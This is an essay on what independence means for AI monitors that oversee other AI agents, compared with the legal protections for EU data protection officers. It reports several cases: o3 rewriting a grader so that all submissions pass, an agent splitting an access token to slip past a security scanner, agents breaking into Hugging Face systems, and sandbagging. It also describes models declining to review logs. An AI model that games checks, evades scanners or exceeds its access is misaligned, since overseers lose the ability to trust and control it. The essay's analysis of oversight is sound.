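# Independence requirements for AI systems that monitor other AI systems

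## What is an AI monitor, and why compare it with a data protection officer?

An AI monitor is an AI model that reads another model's actions, outputs or reasoning and reports suspected misconduct. Developers, the companies that train AI models, use monitors because their models increasingly work as agents that run commands, edit files and browse websites for hours or days at a stretch, and soon produce more logs than any human staff could read. Often the same company trains the monitored model, runs the monitor and decides how to respond to its reports. That company has a large stake in the result, which raises the question of how far its monitoring can be trusted.

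European lawmakers faced a similar problem in data protection. Many organisations in the EU must appoint a data protection officer, who checks how the organisation handles personal data and is usually an employee. A short set of rules protects the officer's independence, and courts and regulators have spent years interpreting them. Whether any of this carries over to AI depends on what a monitor does and on what "independent" can mean for software.

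### From a record to a flag

Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, describe a coding agent that cheated on a test. In a task from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, OpenAI's model o3 had to build a system to solve a programming-contest problem, and an automatic grader would score the result. The agent found that it shared a code library with the grader, and it rewrote the scoring function so that every submission would pass. It wrote in its reasoning that "the official scorer will believe every submission is correct". Researchers call this reward hacking, which means getting the score without doing the task.

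A monitor for such an agent starts from the record of the session. *Back to Basics* (2026), a paper on monitoring agents that use tools, writes the record as a list of pairs,

$$\mathcal{T} = ((a_1, o_1), \dots, (a_n, o_n)),$$

where each $a_i$ is an action, such as the edit to the scoring function, and each $o_i$ is the output that came back. The monitor $M$ receives the user's task $x$ and some view of the record, and returns a number $s$, the suspicion score.

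Designers choose how much of the record the monitor sees. *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (2026) removes the agent's reasoning and leaves only the user's requests, the tool calls and their outputs, because training can make written reasoning illegible and the reasoning does not always match how the model reached its decision. In the o3 case, the reasoning stated the plan outright, so a monitor with access to it could easily detect the plan. Without the reasoning, a monitor would have had to rely on the edit itself.

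The same paper defines a monitor as a model plus a prompt, so a new prompt on the same model makes a new monitor. The prompt also sets the scoring scale. In *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for monitors, the score runs from 0 to 100 and works roughly as a probability, where 100 means certainty that the agent did something unacceptable and 50 means complete uncertainty. *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring* uses a scale of 1 to 10, which did much better than a plain yes or no when the monitor could raise only a few false alarms. If the monitor returns no usable score, for instance because it refuses the job, the researchers enter a 5, so a refusal counts as a pass when the threshold is 5 or higher. When Hall and Thompson tried to use two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Opus 5, as monitors, both declined to review the logs.

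A score triggers nothing until somebody decides how high is too high. That decision falls to the operator, meaning whoever runs the monitor and decides what happens to its reports. Any record that scores above the operator's threshold produces a flag, a report that something looks wrong. A false flag reports harmless conduct. A miss is misconduct that the monitor leaves unreported. For a given monitor, lowering the threshold buys fewer misses at the price of more false flags, and *Back to Basics* puts the resulting problem as

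$$\max_{M} \Pr[s > q_{\alpha} \mid y = 1] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \Pr[s > q_{\alpha} \mid y = 0] \leq \alpha,$$

where $y$ is 1 if the agent pursued a malicious side task and 0 if it did not. The operator first settles what share $\alpha$ of harmless records it can afford to flag, then finds the threshold $q_{\alpha}$ that gives this share on a sample of harmless records. The best monitor is the one that catches the most misconduct at that threshold.

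Hall and Thompson ran this kind of test on agent logs that human reviewers had labelled. Every monitor they tried identified the o3 case as reward hacking. At a false-flag rate of 5%, the strongest monitors caught nearly all of the reward hacking and around 80% of the sandbagging, where an agent hides what it can do.

When most sessions are harmless, a monitor that flags 5% of them can raise far more false flags than true ones. If an operator runs 100,000 sessions and 100 contain misconduct, a monitor that catches 80% of the misconduct and flags 5% of everything else raises 80 true flags and 4,995 false ones. A reviewer then has to check about 63 flags to find one real case. Operators at scale need a far lower false-positive rate. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, OpenAI monitored tens of millions of internal coding sessions over five months, and about 1,000 conversations triggered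 moderate-severity alerts, many of them attacks the company had staged. Reviewers can manage that many alerts, but the count doesn't measure how much the monitor missed.

Monitors differ in what happens after they flag something. In the simplest design, a human supervisor reads the record. Other monitors can intervene directly. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes one built in response to an agent that evaded a security scanner. The scanner had blocked the agent after detecting an access token in its code, so the agent split the token in two, disguised the pieces and rejoined them while the program ran. Because each step could look acceptable on its own, the new monitor reads the whole sequence of actions. It can pause the session and alert the user, who may let the work continue if the flag was false. Other systems run several checks before involving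 a person. The one in OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) starts with probes that read a model's internal activity, then uses a reviewing model and an investigative agent.

All of this assumes that the monitor reports what it finds. A monitor is called trusted if its operator is confident that it would not deliberately hide misconduct. Trusted monitors are usually weaker models, too limited to raise much worry about hidden plans of their own. The operator lacks this confidence in an untrusted monitor, often because it is as capable as the monitored model or is a copy of it. A trusted monitor may still miss a lot because it cannot follow what a stronger model is doing, which is why operators are tempted to use untrusted ones.

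### Two senses of independence

People who ask for an "independent" monitor can mean either of two things, and a monitor can have one without the other.

Institutional independence means that nobody with an interest in the verdict can influence it. This is what lawyers and auditors normally mean by independence. The threats come from people, such as an executive who wants a product released on time or a team that wants to keep its model out of an incident report.

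A monitor is statistically independent of the model it monitors if it is no more likely to err on the cases where that model errs. Suppose an agent and its monitor each judge the same 100 forbidden shortcuts, and each misclassifies ten as permitted. The agent then takes the ten shortcuts it misclassified. If the monitor's mistakes are random with respect to the agent's, it will let through about one of those ten. If it makes exactly the same mistakes, it will let through all ten. The monitor is 90% accurate on the full set in both cases, so an accuracy score would not distinguish them. They differ in error correlation, the degree to which two models fail on the same cases more often than expected by chance, given their accuracy.

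An investigation in the summer of 2026 had considerable institutional independence but a weak claim to statistical independence. In July, agents that OpenAI was running on a hacking benchmark broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two METR employees and a contractor from another research group investigated and published their findings as METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR took no payment from OpenAI, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000, and OpenAI could redact non-public information. METR's independence was therefore imperfect, but the investigators did not work for OpenAI, and OpenAI did not write their conclusions.

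They had about 1,300 transcripts to review, however, and handed much of the reading to AI agents. One of these models, GPT-5.6 Sol, was also among those OpenAI had launched in the benchmark runs under investigation. METR warned, in a passage that Hall and Thompson quote, that this model "would often uncritically adopt the perspective of the agent" whose transcript it was reviewing. A reviewer's verdict can therefore shift towards the reviewed agent's own account even if nobody at the company applies pressure. But the warning does not show that the reviewer and the agent shared the same blind spots, and it does not separate GPT-5.6 Sol's reading of its own transcripts from its reading of others.

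In a hypothetical reverse case, a developer licenses a monitor from a competitor that trained it on different data, and careful tests find no overlap between the monitor's misses and the agent's misjudgements. The week before a launch, the head of product finds the flags a nuisance and has the threshold raised from 60 to 90. A session like o3's, with a score of 85, now passes without a flag. The check no longer works, even though the monitor's errors are still unlike the agent's.

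### The data protection officer

The officer's position comes from the European Parliament and Council's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR. Article 37 requires public authorities to appoint an officer, except for courts acting as courts. It also requires one in any organisation whose core business involves regular and systematic monitoring of people on a large scale, as an advertising network's does, or large-scale processing of especially sensitive data such as health or criminal records. National law can require officers in other cases. Germany's statute, as it applied in 2018, also required one in companies that generally had at least ten people working on automated processing of personal data.

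Under Article 39, the officer informs and advises the controller (the organisation that decides why and how personal data are processed) and monitors whether it complies with the law and its own policies. The officer also advises on impact assessments on request, cooperates with the supervisory authority (the public regulator for data protection) and serves as its contact point. The monitoring task is the one that resembles an AI monitor's work. Under Article 38, the controller may not tell the officer how to do the job, or dismiss or penalise them for doing it, and must make sure that the officer's other duties create no conflict of interests.

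The officer is often an ordinary employee. In the Court of Justice of the EU's *X-FAB Dresden GmbH & Co. KG v FC* (2023), the officer had worked for his company since 1993 and was given the role in 2015. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, surveyed their officers, and all 69 who responded were members of staff, according to its *Role of the Data Protection Officers in EU institutions* (2025). The GDPR also lets a controller hire an outsider on a service contract. The Court of Justice applies the protection against dismissal to both employees and contractors, because the controller can end either arrangement.

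A data protection officer is a better comparison for an AI monitor than a judge or an outside regulator, because the organisation under scrutiny appoints the officer, pays the salary and can end the role. The parties to a case do not employ or pay the judge. EU law requires supervisory authorities to have "complete independence", meaning freedom from any external influence. A monitor that a developer selects, pays for and can switch off would fail that standard, and applying it would tell us little more than that developers should not monitor their own models at all. For officers, the law requires functional independence, which means freedom to carry out their checks without interference while remaining inside the organisation.

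Oversight from inside an organization has some advantages. The EDPS points out that data protection officers can step in early because they are part of the institution, and warns that distance may make an external officer's advice late or ill-informed. METR's investigators, who were outsiders, planned two days at OpenAI but went back twice, partly because the first sets of transcripts were incomplete. A developer's own monitor can read every session while it is still running.

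### Where the comparison strains

The law on data protection officers assumes that an officer is a person whose career can be harmed. The EDPS worries about officers on fixed-term contracts who see a link between their advice and their chances of renewal, and it counts a delayed promotion, or even the threat of a penalty, as punishment. An AI monitor has no career, which may protect it from such pressure, but its operator doesn't need threats because the operator can change the monitor's prompt or threshold directly, without resistance.

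Operators can also copy and retrain a monitor, which they cannot do with an officer. A developer could test twenty versions and keep the most lenient, or train a monitor to stop raising flags the developer finds inconvenient. It could even use a copy of the monitored model as the monitor. Data protection law has no rule for this last case because people cannot be copied. Its rules on officers deal almost entirely with institutional independence, and any support they give for statistical independence is indirect, mainly through the ban on conflicting roles.

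The parties also do not correspond exactly. A data protection officer checks the organisation that employs him or her, whereas an AI monitor checks a model run by the monitor's own operator. That operator sometimes badly wants the truth about its model and sometimes wants to ship it. The model may have aims that the operator does not share, so interference could come from the model as well as from the operator.

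Finally, some monitors have more power than any officer. According to the EDPS, the officer cannot impose sanctions, and the controller remains responsible for compliance. An officer whose advice is not followed can take the matter to top management and, in the EU institutions, to the EDPS, even without telling the institution. OpenAI's monitor for long-running agents can stop an agent's work, at least until the user overrules it. Under the EDPS's guidance, making the officer responsible for compliance would create a conflict of interests, because the officer would decide matters that he or she is supposed to review.

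## What does it mean that an officer takes no instructions?

A data protection officer cannot order the controller to do anything, so the role is useful only if the officer can give an honest opinion and the people in charge hear it. Article 38(3) of the GDPR obliges the controller to ensure that the officer "does not receive any instructions regarding the exercise of those tasks", meaning the tasks in Article 39. It also bans dismissing or penalising the officer for performing them, and requires the officer to "directly report to the highest management level". Article 38(5) binds the officer to secrecy or confidentiality about the work. Recital 97, in the regulation's explanatory preamble, gives the general aim that officers should be able to do their job "in an independent manner", whether or not the controller employs them.

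The ban on instructions covers only the officer's tasks as an officer. A company lawyer who spends two days a week as data protection officer still takes orders as a lawyer on the other three. This arrangement is common. Of the 69 officers who answered the EDPS survey, only 19 held the role full-time.

### Protecting the task

The Court of Justice of the European Union read these provisions together in *Leistritz* (2022), a case about an officer who lost her job in a company reorganisation. The court had to interpret the ban on dismissal, and it held that officers need independence to carry out their tasks in line with the GDPR's objective of a high and consistent level of protection for the people whose data organisations process. It found that this ban, like the ban on instructions, the direct reporting line and the duty of confidentiality, serves the officer's functional independence and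 therefore the effectiveness of the regulation.

On this reasoning, the officer is protected for the benefit of the customers, patients and employees whose data the organisation holds, so the protection covers only decisions that harm the officer because of the officer's work for them. It does not govern the employment relationship as a whole, partly because EU lawmakers adopted the GDPR under their power to legislate on data protection, while general rules on job security belong to social policy. An employer that cuts every employee's bonus can therefore cut the officer's too, but it may not cut the officer's alone in response to an unwelcome report.

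### What counts as an instruction

The outcome of *Leistritz* did not depend on what counts as an instruction, and the GDPR does not define the word. The EDPS answers the question in detail in its December 2025 guidance. That guidance covers EU institutions, which have their own data protection regulation with nearly the same wording on this point. For a private company, the guidance is persuasive but not binding.

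An order from a superior to approve a database is clearly an instruction. The EDPS also includes indirect pressure that officers may feel to compromise their independence. A fixed-term officer's fear of losing a renewal over unwelcome advice counts even if nobody has made a threat, and an outside officer on a service contract can face the same pressure. The regulation for EU institutions sets a term of three to five years, and the EDPS recommends five. A longer term makes the problem less frequent, but an officer who hopes for reappointment still faces it near the end of the term.

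A manager who appraises part-time officers mainly on their other job can also influence them without ever mentioning data protection. The EDPS therefore prefers to place the officer outside any operational department.

A requirement to get approval can also work as an instruction, because a person who can withhold approval can ask for changes. Under the guidance, nobody may require officers to clear their advice before they give it. The EDPS applies the same reasoning to the officer's annual work programme. Officers should show the programme to senior management but should not need its consent, and they should be free to change their audit and training plans during the year. If a manager at a hospital could strike an audit of the patient-records system from the officer's plan, the manager could prevent any finding about that system without telling the officer what to conclude.

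The EDPS suggests an internal audit to check that the officer is independent. Auditors may examine whether the organisation's structure protects the officer, for instance whether the officer's reports reach the board unedited. They should not examine the content of the officer's advice, because that would put the officer's independence at risk.

This restriction has a drawback, because an officer can be fully independent and bad at the job. The EDPS considers itself unable to assess an officer's day-to-day work and encourages officers to develop their own performance measures. Beyond those measures, the main check is the annual appraisal, and top management must contribute to the part that concerns the officer's data protection duties. Management therefore helps to grade an officer whose advice it may not dictate, and the ban on penalties is supposed to keep the grade fair.

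### Access, resources and dissent

Freedom from instructions achieves little if management never hears the officer's advice. Direct reporting means that the officer reports straight to the people who decide, so a head of department cannot soften a report on its way up. The EDPS expects institutions to invite officers to senior meetings when data processing is on the agenda and to let them give their views both orally and in writing. If management intends to take a decision that the officer considers unlawful, the officer should be able to give a dissenting opinion to whoever makes the final decision. Management can still go ahead, but it can't later claim that it didn't know about the objection.

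The controller also has to involve the officer early enough for the advice to make a difference, which for a new IT system means the planning phase. Even an officer who takes no instructions can do little to change a system if they first hear of it on launch day, when the organisation has already built it.

Officers also need access and time. They have access to personal data, processing operations and premises as far as their tasks require. In an example from the EDPS, an official who spends 10% of a 200-day working year on the role has 20 days for it. The officers' network meets twice a year, and each meeting can take up to four days including travel, which leaves about 12 days for everything else. A controller that allots so little time could make the job impossible while fully complying with the ban on instructions.

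The duty of confidentiality supports the officer's independence. Anyone may consult an EU institution's officer without going through official channels, and the EDPS wants the institution's rules on investigations to preserve confidentiality towards management too. An employee who suspects that her own department keeps unlawful files is more likely to report it if her manager can't make the officer reveal her name.

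### Why one officer and not two?

Management can also influence the advice it gets by choosing the adviser. TLfDI's *7. Tätigkeitsbericht zum Datenschutz nach der DS-GVO 2024*, the annual report of the data protection authority in the German state of Thuringia, addresses this problem in a section on whether a controller can appoint several data protection officers who share the post and stand in for one another. It concludes that each area of responsibility can generally have only one officer.

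Its main reason was that management could otherwise choose which officer to involve, and when. If one of two equal officers is strict and the other relaxed, a manager with a doubtful project can take it to the relaxed one. The strict officer keeps the title and salary and receives no instructions, but stops getting the difficult questions. The TLfDI regards this as incompatible with the ban on penalising officers, which it reads broadly. It also objects that more people than necessary would have unrestricted access to personal data.

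The authority allows an exception where an organisation can divide the responsibilities clearly and sensibly. Appointing an officer only for employee data will usually not qualify, because the work requires an overview of everything the controller does. An officer may have assistants, and a deputy who takes over during a long absence or when the officer has a conflict of interests in a particular case.

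This is one regional authority's interpretation, and its main argument depends on management deciding which officer sees what. If two officers both reviewed every project, management would not have that choice, although it could still follow whichever opinion it preferred. The TLfDI does not discuss that arrangement, and its objection about access to data would still apply.

### Complete independence

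The stricter standard for supervisory authorities goes back to Directive 95/46, the GDPR's predecessor, which required them to act "with complete independence". The Court of Justice interpreted that phrase in three cases against member states.

*Commission v Germany* (2010), decided by the Court of Justice of the European Union, concerned whether state governments could scrutinise the regional authorities that supervised private companies. The directive required these authorities to have "complete" independence. Germany argued that this meant only functional independence, or independence from the companies they supervised, and that government scrutiny was just the administration checking itself. The court disagreed, holding that "complete" ruled out any external influence, direct or indirect, including influence from the state.

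The judges accepted that the governments only aimed to keep the authorities within the law. But a government could have interests of its own in a case. It might be a partner in a project that processed the data, want access to a company's databases for tax or policing, or want to be lenient with a company that mattered to the regional economy. The mere risk of political influence was therefore enough to breach the directive.

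One reason was the risk of "prior compliance", the judgment's term for an authority adjusting its decisions in advance because it knows how whoever scrutinises it tends to decide. Peers (2014), writing about the later Hungarian case, notes that people might often call this self-censorship. It is hard to prove because it requires no order or threat, and the file may show only a lenient decision. A rule that applied only to proven influence would miss most such cases. The judges also wanted the authorities to stay above any suspicion of partiality, and an authority can come under suspicion without having done anything wrong.

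Germany objected that officials with power over citizens and companies should answer to a government, and the government to parliament. The Court of Justice replied that democratic control could take other forms. Parliament or the government may appoint an authority's leadership, legislators may define its powers and require it to report to parliament, and courts may review what it does, none of which lets a minister rewrite an individual decision.

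Austria had freed the members of its data protection commission from instructions. In *European Commission v Republic of Austria* (2012), the Court of Justice of the European Union called this essential but not sufficient for independence. The member who ran the commission's daily business was a federal official, and a superior in the civil service supervised and appraised him. The commission's staff were officials of the Federal Chancellery, and the Chancellor had a right to information about every aspect of its work. The court thought it conceivable that, even if the superior never gave an instruction, being appraised for promotion could lead the member to comply in advance with what the superior wanted.

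The last of the three cases, the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Commission v Hungary* (2014), concerned a supervisor's term of office. Hungary had appointed him for six years from September 2008, but it created a new authority and ended his term in December 2011. It argued that an authority was independent as long as nobody interfered with its work, regardless of who led it. The court held that if a state could break its own rules on terms of office, a supervisor would face the threat of early removal throughout the term and could comply with the state's wishes in advance. It also held that changing the institutional model did not justify ending the term early.

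Hungary also argued that the hope of a second term could have the same effect as the fear of losing the first, so the Commission's logic would forbid reappointment altogether. The court did not answer this argument, which is close to the EDPS's own concern about officers whose contracts are up for renewal.

### What the officer lacks by comparison

Much like the Austrian official, an ordinary data protection officer takes no instructions but depends on an employer for appraisal and promotion. The Court of Justice found this arrangement unacceptable in a supervisory authority, but it is normal for an officer. The law bars states from setting up a structure that could put pressure on an authority, but it only bars a controller from using such a structure against the officer.

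That leaves a gap when officers censor themselves. An officer who softens a report in the hope of promotion may have received no instruction and suffered no penalty, so there may be no clear breach to complain about. The EDPS narrows the gap by counting indirect pressure as instruction, but the pressure remains as long as the employer decides on pay and promotion.

The difference in powers is just as large. Directive 95/46 gave authorities powers such as ordering the erasure of data, banning processing and bringing legal proceedings, whereas an officer can investigate and advise. The controller should give the officer's advice due consideration but may reject it. The EDPS gives the example of an officer who considers a project high-risk and recommends a data protection impact assessment, a formal study of the risks to the people concerned. The controller may disagree about the risk, but it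 may not dismiss the officer for giving the advice.

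## When may an independent officer be dismissed?

Article 38(3) of the GDPR forbids an employer from dismissing a data protection officer for performing the role, but not for other reasons. A dispute under the GDPR alone therefore tends to depend on the employer's motive. An employer that wants to remove a strict officer has good reason to hide that motive and can cite a reorganisation, poor work or a conflict with the officer's other job, though sometimes the stated reason is the real one. German law and the rules for EU institutions add protections that depend less on proving motive.

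An employer can remove an officer from the role and keep them on in another job, or it can end their employment contract, which also ends the role. The ban can apply to both, but the difference matters when an officer is bad at the role and has done nothing to deserve being fired.

### Outsourcing the officer

The leading case is *Leistritz AG v LH* (2022), from the Court of Justice of the European Union. LH became head of legal affairs at Leistritz, a German company, on 15 January 2018 and its data protection officer on 1 February. On 13 July the company gave her notice, effective 15 August, because it planned to outsource its legal work and data protection service.

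Under the GDPR alone, Leistritz might well have been allowed to dismiss its officer, since a company can outsource a department for reasons unrelated to anything the officer did. German law is stricter. An employer may end an officer's contract only for just cause, which the Civil Code defines as circumstances that make it unreasonable to expect the employer to keep the employee even until the notice period runs out. A court weighs the interests of both sides, and the employer must act within two weeks of learning the facts. The same test applies to removing the officer from the role, and the officer's job stays protected for a year after the role ends. In private companies, these German protections cover only officers whom the law required the company to appoint.

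The lower courts held that the reorganisation was not just cause for dismissal. On appeal, the LArbG Nürnberg also held, in *Feststellung der Unwirksamkeit einer Kündigung eines Datenschutzbeauftragten* (2020), that an ordinary notice could not be converted into a termination for just cause. Under German law an act that breaches a statutory ban is generally void, so on this view LH still had her job.

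Germany's Federal Labour Court then asked the Court of Justice whether the GDPR allows a national rule that protects officers even from dismissals unrelated to their work. If the GDPR did not allow it, Leistritz would win. Most German commentators thought the rule was a matter of employment law that the EU had no power to override. A minority objected that the rule put companies under economic pressure to keep an officer indefinitely after appointing one.

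The CJEU answered that member states may require just cause for any dismissal, because general job protection belongs to social policy, where they can go further than EU law. But it said national protection must not undermine the aims of the GDPR. It would do so if it prevented an employer from ever dismissing an officer who no longer has the professional qualities for the role or doesn't carry out the tasks as the GDPR requires, since such an officer does little for the people the protection is meant to serve.

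Just cause is the standard for dismissing someone without notice, and ordinary carelessness may not meet it. A court that applied the Civil Code strictly could therefore keep a weak officer in place for years, which is what the limit is meant to prevent. The Court of Justice did not say how bad an officer must be before EU law overrides national law, so German courts will have to decide.

The minority's objection also has some force, because a company in Leistritz's position has to keep paying for a post it no longer wants. But a company could also remove a troublesome officer by outsourcing the work to a more accommodating contractor and calling it a reorganisation. The just-cause rule spares the officer from having to prove that the reorganisation was a pretext, which would be difficult.

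### An officer with a conflict of interests

In *X-FAB Dresden*, a data protection officer lost that role but kept his job. FC, as the court calls him, chaired the company's works council, the elected body that represents employees. In 2015 X-FAB, its parent company and the parent's other German subsidiaries each appointed him data protection officer, to ensure the same level of data protection across the group. On 1 December 2017 they all removed him with immediate effect. As a precaution, they repeated the removal on 25 May 2018, the day the GDPR began to apply.

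Thuringia's data protection authority had requested FC's removal. X-FAB argued that it had just cause to dismiss him because nobody could be both chair of the works council and data protection officer. FC asked the German courts to declare that he was still the officer, and won at first instance and on appeal.

The Court of Justice of the EU applied the reasoning of *Leistritz* to an officer's removal from the role, so national law may require just cause even if the removal has nothing to do with the officer's work. But the court set a second limit on this protection. An employer must be able to remove an officer who cannot, or can no longer, work independently because of a conflict of interests. Otherwise a rule meant to secure the officer's independence would keep someone in the role who isn't independent. The court left the German judges to decide whether their law met this condition,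 and gave them a test for when two roles conflict.

An employer could misuse this exception by creating a conflict and then citing it as the reason for removal, since the employer often assigns the officer's other duties. Nothing in the judgment suggests that FC's employers did this, and an outside authority had raised the possible conflict. The judgment does not discuss whether an employer should have to remove the conflicting duty before it removes the officer.

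The court decided a parallel German case, C-560/21, on the same day, 9 February 2023. According to L&E Global's *Germany* (2023), the employer argued that the officer's role conflicted with his regular work, and the officer replied that the employer had no just cause. When the case returned to Germany, the Federal Labour Court (Bundesarbeitsgericht) confirmed in *9 AZR 621/19* (2023) that the special protection against removal from the role is compatible with EU law.

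### An officer who would not report

A judgment of 16 September 2026 by the regional labour court in Munich gives an example of an officer who failed in her tasks. According to extracts from the judgment in Albrecht's *LAG München* (2026), she had for years met the finance director every month for about half an hour to go through the most important projects. Top management also received a one-page summary roughly every quarter. The reports stopped after a reorganisation in autumn 2023, which she opposed.

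On 30 August 2024 a managing director asked the officer to report on whether and how she was doing the job. She replied that an officer decides independently how to document the work and report to top management. She wrote that she kept a file of cases but could not share it because it contained confidential enquiries. She also considered a request to record her work in the company's own software to be incompatible with her role.

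The judges held that the officer has a duty, as well as a right, to report to top management. Nobody had asked for confidential details, and she could have written the report in any form she liked. Since she gave no report, her objection to the software did not help her. She had also failed either to advise on impact assessments for high-risk projects or to pass her advice on properly. The court found just cause to remove her from the role, but held that the same grounds did not justify ending her employment without notice.

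Her objection to the software had some basis. The EDPS treats a requirement to get approval as an instruction, and a compulsory template could conceivably shape what an officer records. But management can't act on advice it never receives, and it can't tell whether an officer is doing the job if the officer discloses nothing about the work. Treating her role as officer separately from her employment contract let the court address that problem without taking away her livelihood.

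### The officer who was also a researcher

The GDPR also applies in Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, which belong to the European Economic Area but not to the EU. The EFTA Court interprets it for these countries, and considered dismissal in *Rainer Silbernagl v Universität Liechtenstein* (2025).

Silbernagl worked half-time as the University of Liechtenstein's data protection officer and was also a postdoctoral researcher there. His conduct was faultless, according to the EFTA Surveillance Authority's *Written Observations* (2025). The university decided that the two roles were incompatible and gave him notice in January 2021. It argued in its own *Written Observations* (2025) that he would have had to choose between a career in research and one in the administration. It later appointed an officer who was not a researcher.

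Liechtenstein's data protection act, like Germany's, lets a public body dismiss its data protection officer only for just cause. In May 2024 the Supreme Court held that the University of Liechtenstein could not dismiss its officer, Silbernagl, by ordinary notice, that the notice was void and that the contract still existed. The university objected that it would then have two officers and could dismiss neither by ordinary notice. According to the European Commission's *Written Observations* (2025), the Constitutional Court set the judgment aside. In April 2025 the Supreme Court asked the EFTA Court for an advisory opinion.

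Poland's data protection authority (UODO) interprets the EFTA Court's judgment of 16 December 2025 as giving national lawmakers two options (*Rules on termination of employment with a DPO need to be clarified*, 2026). They may let employers end an officer's employment without just cause, provided that the officer's performance of the tasks is not the reason, or they may require just cause, provided that the requirement does not undermine the aims of the GDPR. The second option matches *Leistritz*. The first shows that any just-cause requirement comes from national law, since the GDPR itself requires only that the employer's reason be unrelated to the officer's tasks.

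Both options concern the end of the employment relationship, so the ban on dismissal covers the officer's employment contract as well as the role. The CJEU had already said in *Leistritz* that ending the contract can count as dismissal, because the officer then loses the role too. An employer therefore can't avoid the ban by ending the officer's employment without formally revoking the appointment.

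In a country without a just-cause rule, such as Poland, only the ban in the GDPR protects an officer from dismissal. The president of Poland's data protection authority, the UODO, concluded from the judgment that Polish law needs specific measures against dismissal. The UODO expects officers with more stable jobs to be more independent and to do better work.

### Who has to prove the reason?

If the reason for a dismissal determines whether it is allowed, it matters a great deal who has to prove that reason. The employer knows why it acted and has the emails, while the officer may have little evidence apart from the timing.

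The French-speaking section of the Brussels Labour Court required an employer to prove that its reasons for dismissing its data protection officer were entirely unrelated to that role. The law firm ALTIUS's *Three months’ protection indemnity for a dismissed DPO* (2025) describes the judgment, which is dated 17 May 2024. The officer was also the company's chief information security officer. The company dismissed him with 13 weeks' salary in place of notice, citing professional shortcomings that it said had nothing to do with data protection. It could not prove this because the two jobs were intertwined and its complaints concerned both.

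The officer had also claimed 17 weeks' salary for a manifestly unreasonable dismissal. The court rejected this claim because the employer's complaints rested on objective facts about his behaviour and skills. The employer still broke the law, because it could not show that the complaints concerned matters outside his protected role.

That goes somewhat further than *Leistritz*, which allows an employer to dismiss an officer who does not perform the tasks properly. An employer that must prove its reasons are unrelated to the role may struggle to dismiss an officer for performing it badly. The Munich court avoided this difficulty by treating the refusal to report as a failure to perform the tasks. A similar distinction could have helped in Brussels, but only if the employer had made clear which failings belonged to which job. For this reason, ALTIUS recommends keeping an officer's other duties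 sufficiently distinct from the officer role.

### What does an officer get after an unlawful dismissal?

The Brussels officer received three months' salary. Neither the GDPR nor Belgian law sets an amount, so the court chose one based on fairness, and it could not award more than he had asked for. The court noted that Belgian law gives higher compensation to other protected employees, such as trade union representatives and victims of harassment. ALTIUS thinks the court would probably have awarded more if he had claimed it.

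An award of this kind compensates the officer but does little for the people whose data the company holds. The officer is still gone, and the successor knows what happened to their predecessor. A company that badly wants to stop an investigation might be willing to pay a few months' salary to do so.

German law treats an unlawful dismissal as void, so an employer cannot get rid of an officer unlawfully by paying compensation. The employer may, however, have to work with an officer it has tried to remove. If it has appointed a replacement in the meantime, as the University of Liechtenstein did, it can also end up with two people who each have a claim to the same post.

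According to ECER's *E-5/25*, the Liechtenstein Supreme Court's third question was whether the GDPR's aim of protecting the officer's functional independence means that an unlawful dismissal must be void and the employment relationship intact. The Polish authority's account of the EFTA Court's judgment covers the permitted grounds for termination but not this question. If the GDPR requires the dismissal to be void, national courts must reinstate officers even where national law normally provides compensation instead. If it doesn't, the strength of the ban depends on the consequences each country imposes for breaking it.

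### Penalties short of dismissal

An employer that cannot dismiss an officer could still make the job miserable. In *Leistritz*, the CJEU held that the GDPR's ban on dismissal and penalties covers any decision that ends the officer's duties, puts the officer at a disadvantage or amounts to a penalty, as long as the decision relates to the officer's tasks. The GDPR does not define a penalty, so the court used the word's everyday meaning.

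The same measure can be lawful or unlawful, depending on the reason for it. A company may promote a better-qualified candidate ahead of the officer, but it may not hold back the officer's promotion because an audit delayed a product launch. The EDPS has good reason to count threats as well, since a threat can work even if the employer never carries it out.

Small disadvantages are harder to trace to a motive than a dismissal, which is a single decision recorded in a dated letter. An officer who loses an assistant, misses a promotion and is no longer invited to project meetings may face three separate decisions, each with a plausible explanation. The Brussels approach to the burden of proof could also help such an officer, though that case concerned only a dismissal.

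### Asking an outsider first

A labour court usually hears about a dismissal after it has happened, and a final answer can take years. LH lost her job in 2018, and the Court of Justice ruled in 2022. For EU institutions, Regulation 2018/1725 adds a check before dismissal. Article 44(8) gives the officer a term of three to five years and allows early dismissal only if the officer no longer meets the requirements for the job and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) consents.

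Two institutions may share an officer, but neither can use the arrangement to appoint the officer for less than the three-year minimum. In an example from the EDPS, an official's term at one institution ends in August 2026, and a second institution appoints the same person for three years from January 2026. The second appointment depends on the first, so it would end after eight months and fail to meet the minimum.

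The European Defence Agency, which supports military cooperation between EU countries, tested the consent rule in 2025. The EDPS's *Decision 55/2025* (24 November 2025) gives the sequence of events, though the published version blacks out most of the dates.

The agency's chief executive first asked the EDPS to consent to the dismissal. The EDPS opened a procedure, requested more information by a set date and said it could not assess the case until it had all of it. The agency did not reply by the deadline. It dismissed the officer and sent the missing documents only afterwards. When the officer told the EDPS about his dismissal, it asked the agency to confirm this. The agency did so the same day, admitted that it should have waited for consent and apologised. The EDPS opened a formal investigation, but the chief executive nevertheless appointed a new officer for four years.

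In its defence, the agency said it had no experience of the procedure and had not meant to undermine the EDPS's powers. It had found the procedure hard to align with its other rules, and nobody at the EDPS had specifically warned it against appointing a successor. It asked for detailed guidelines.

The EDPS found a breach without examining whether the officer had been fit for the post, which it dealt with in a separate file. The law required consent before a dismissal, whatever the reason, so good reasons given later could not make up for the failure to ask. The EDPS argued that if institutions could judge for themselves when they needed consent, they might avoid the rule by giving inadequate reasons for a dismissal, or none.

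The EDPS reprimanded the agency and gave it three months to report what it had done in response. It counted the original request and the apology in the agency's favour, and the appointment of a successor against it. The agency suffered little beyond embarrassment for ignoring the requirement, because the decision did not order it to take the officer back, and by then somebody else had his job.

### The rules since 2026

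Two months later, the EDPS adopted binding rules in *Decisión 01/2026* (2026). The rules cover all the institutions it supervises, including the police agency Europol, and apply to any act that removes an officer from the role, even if the officer stays employed.

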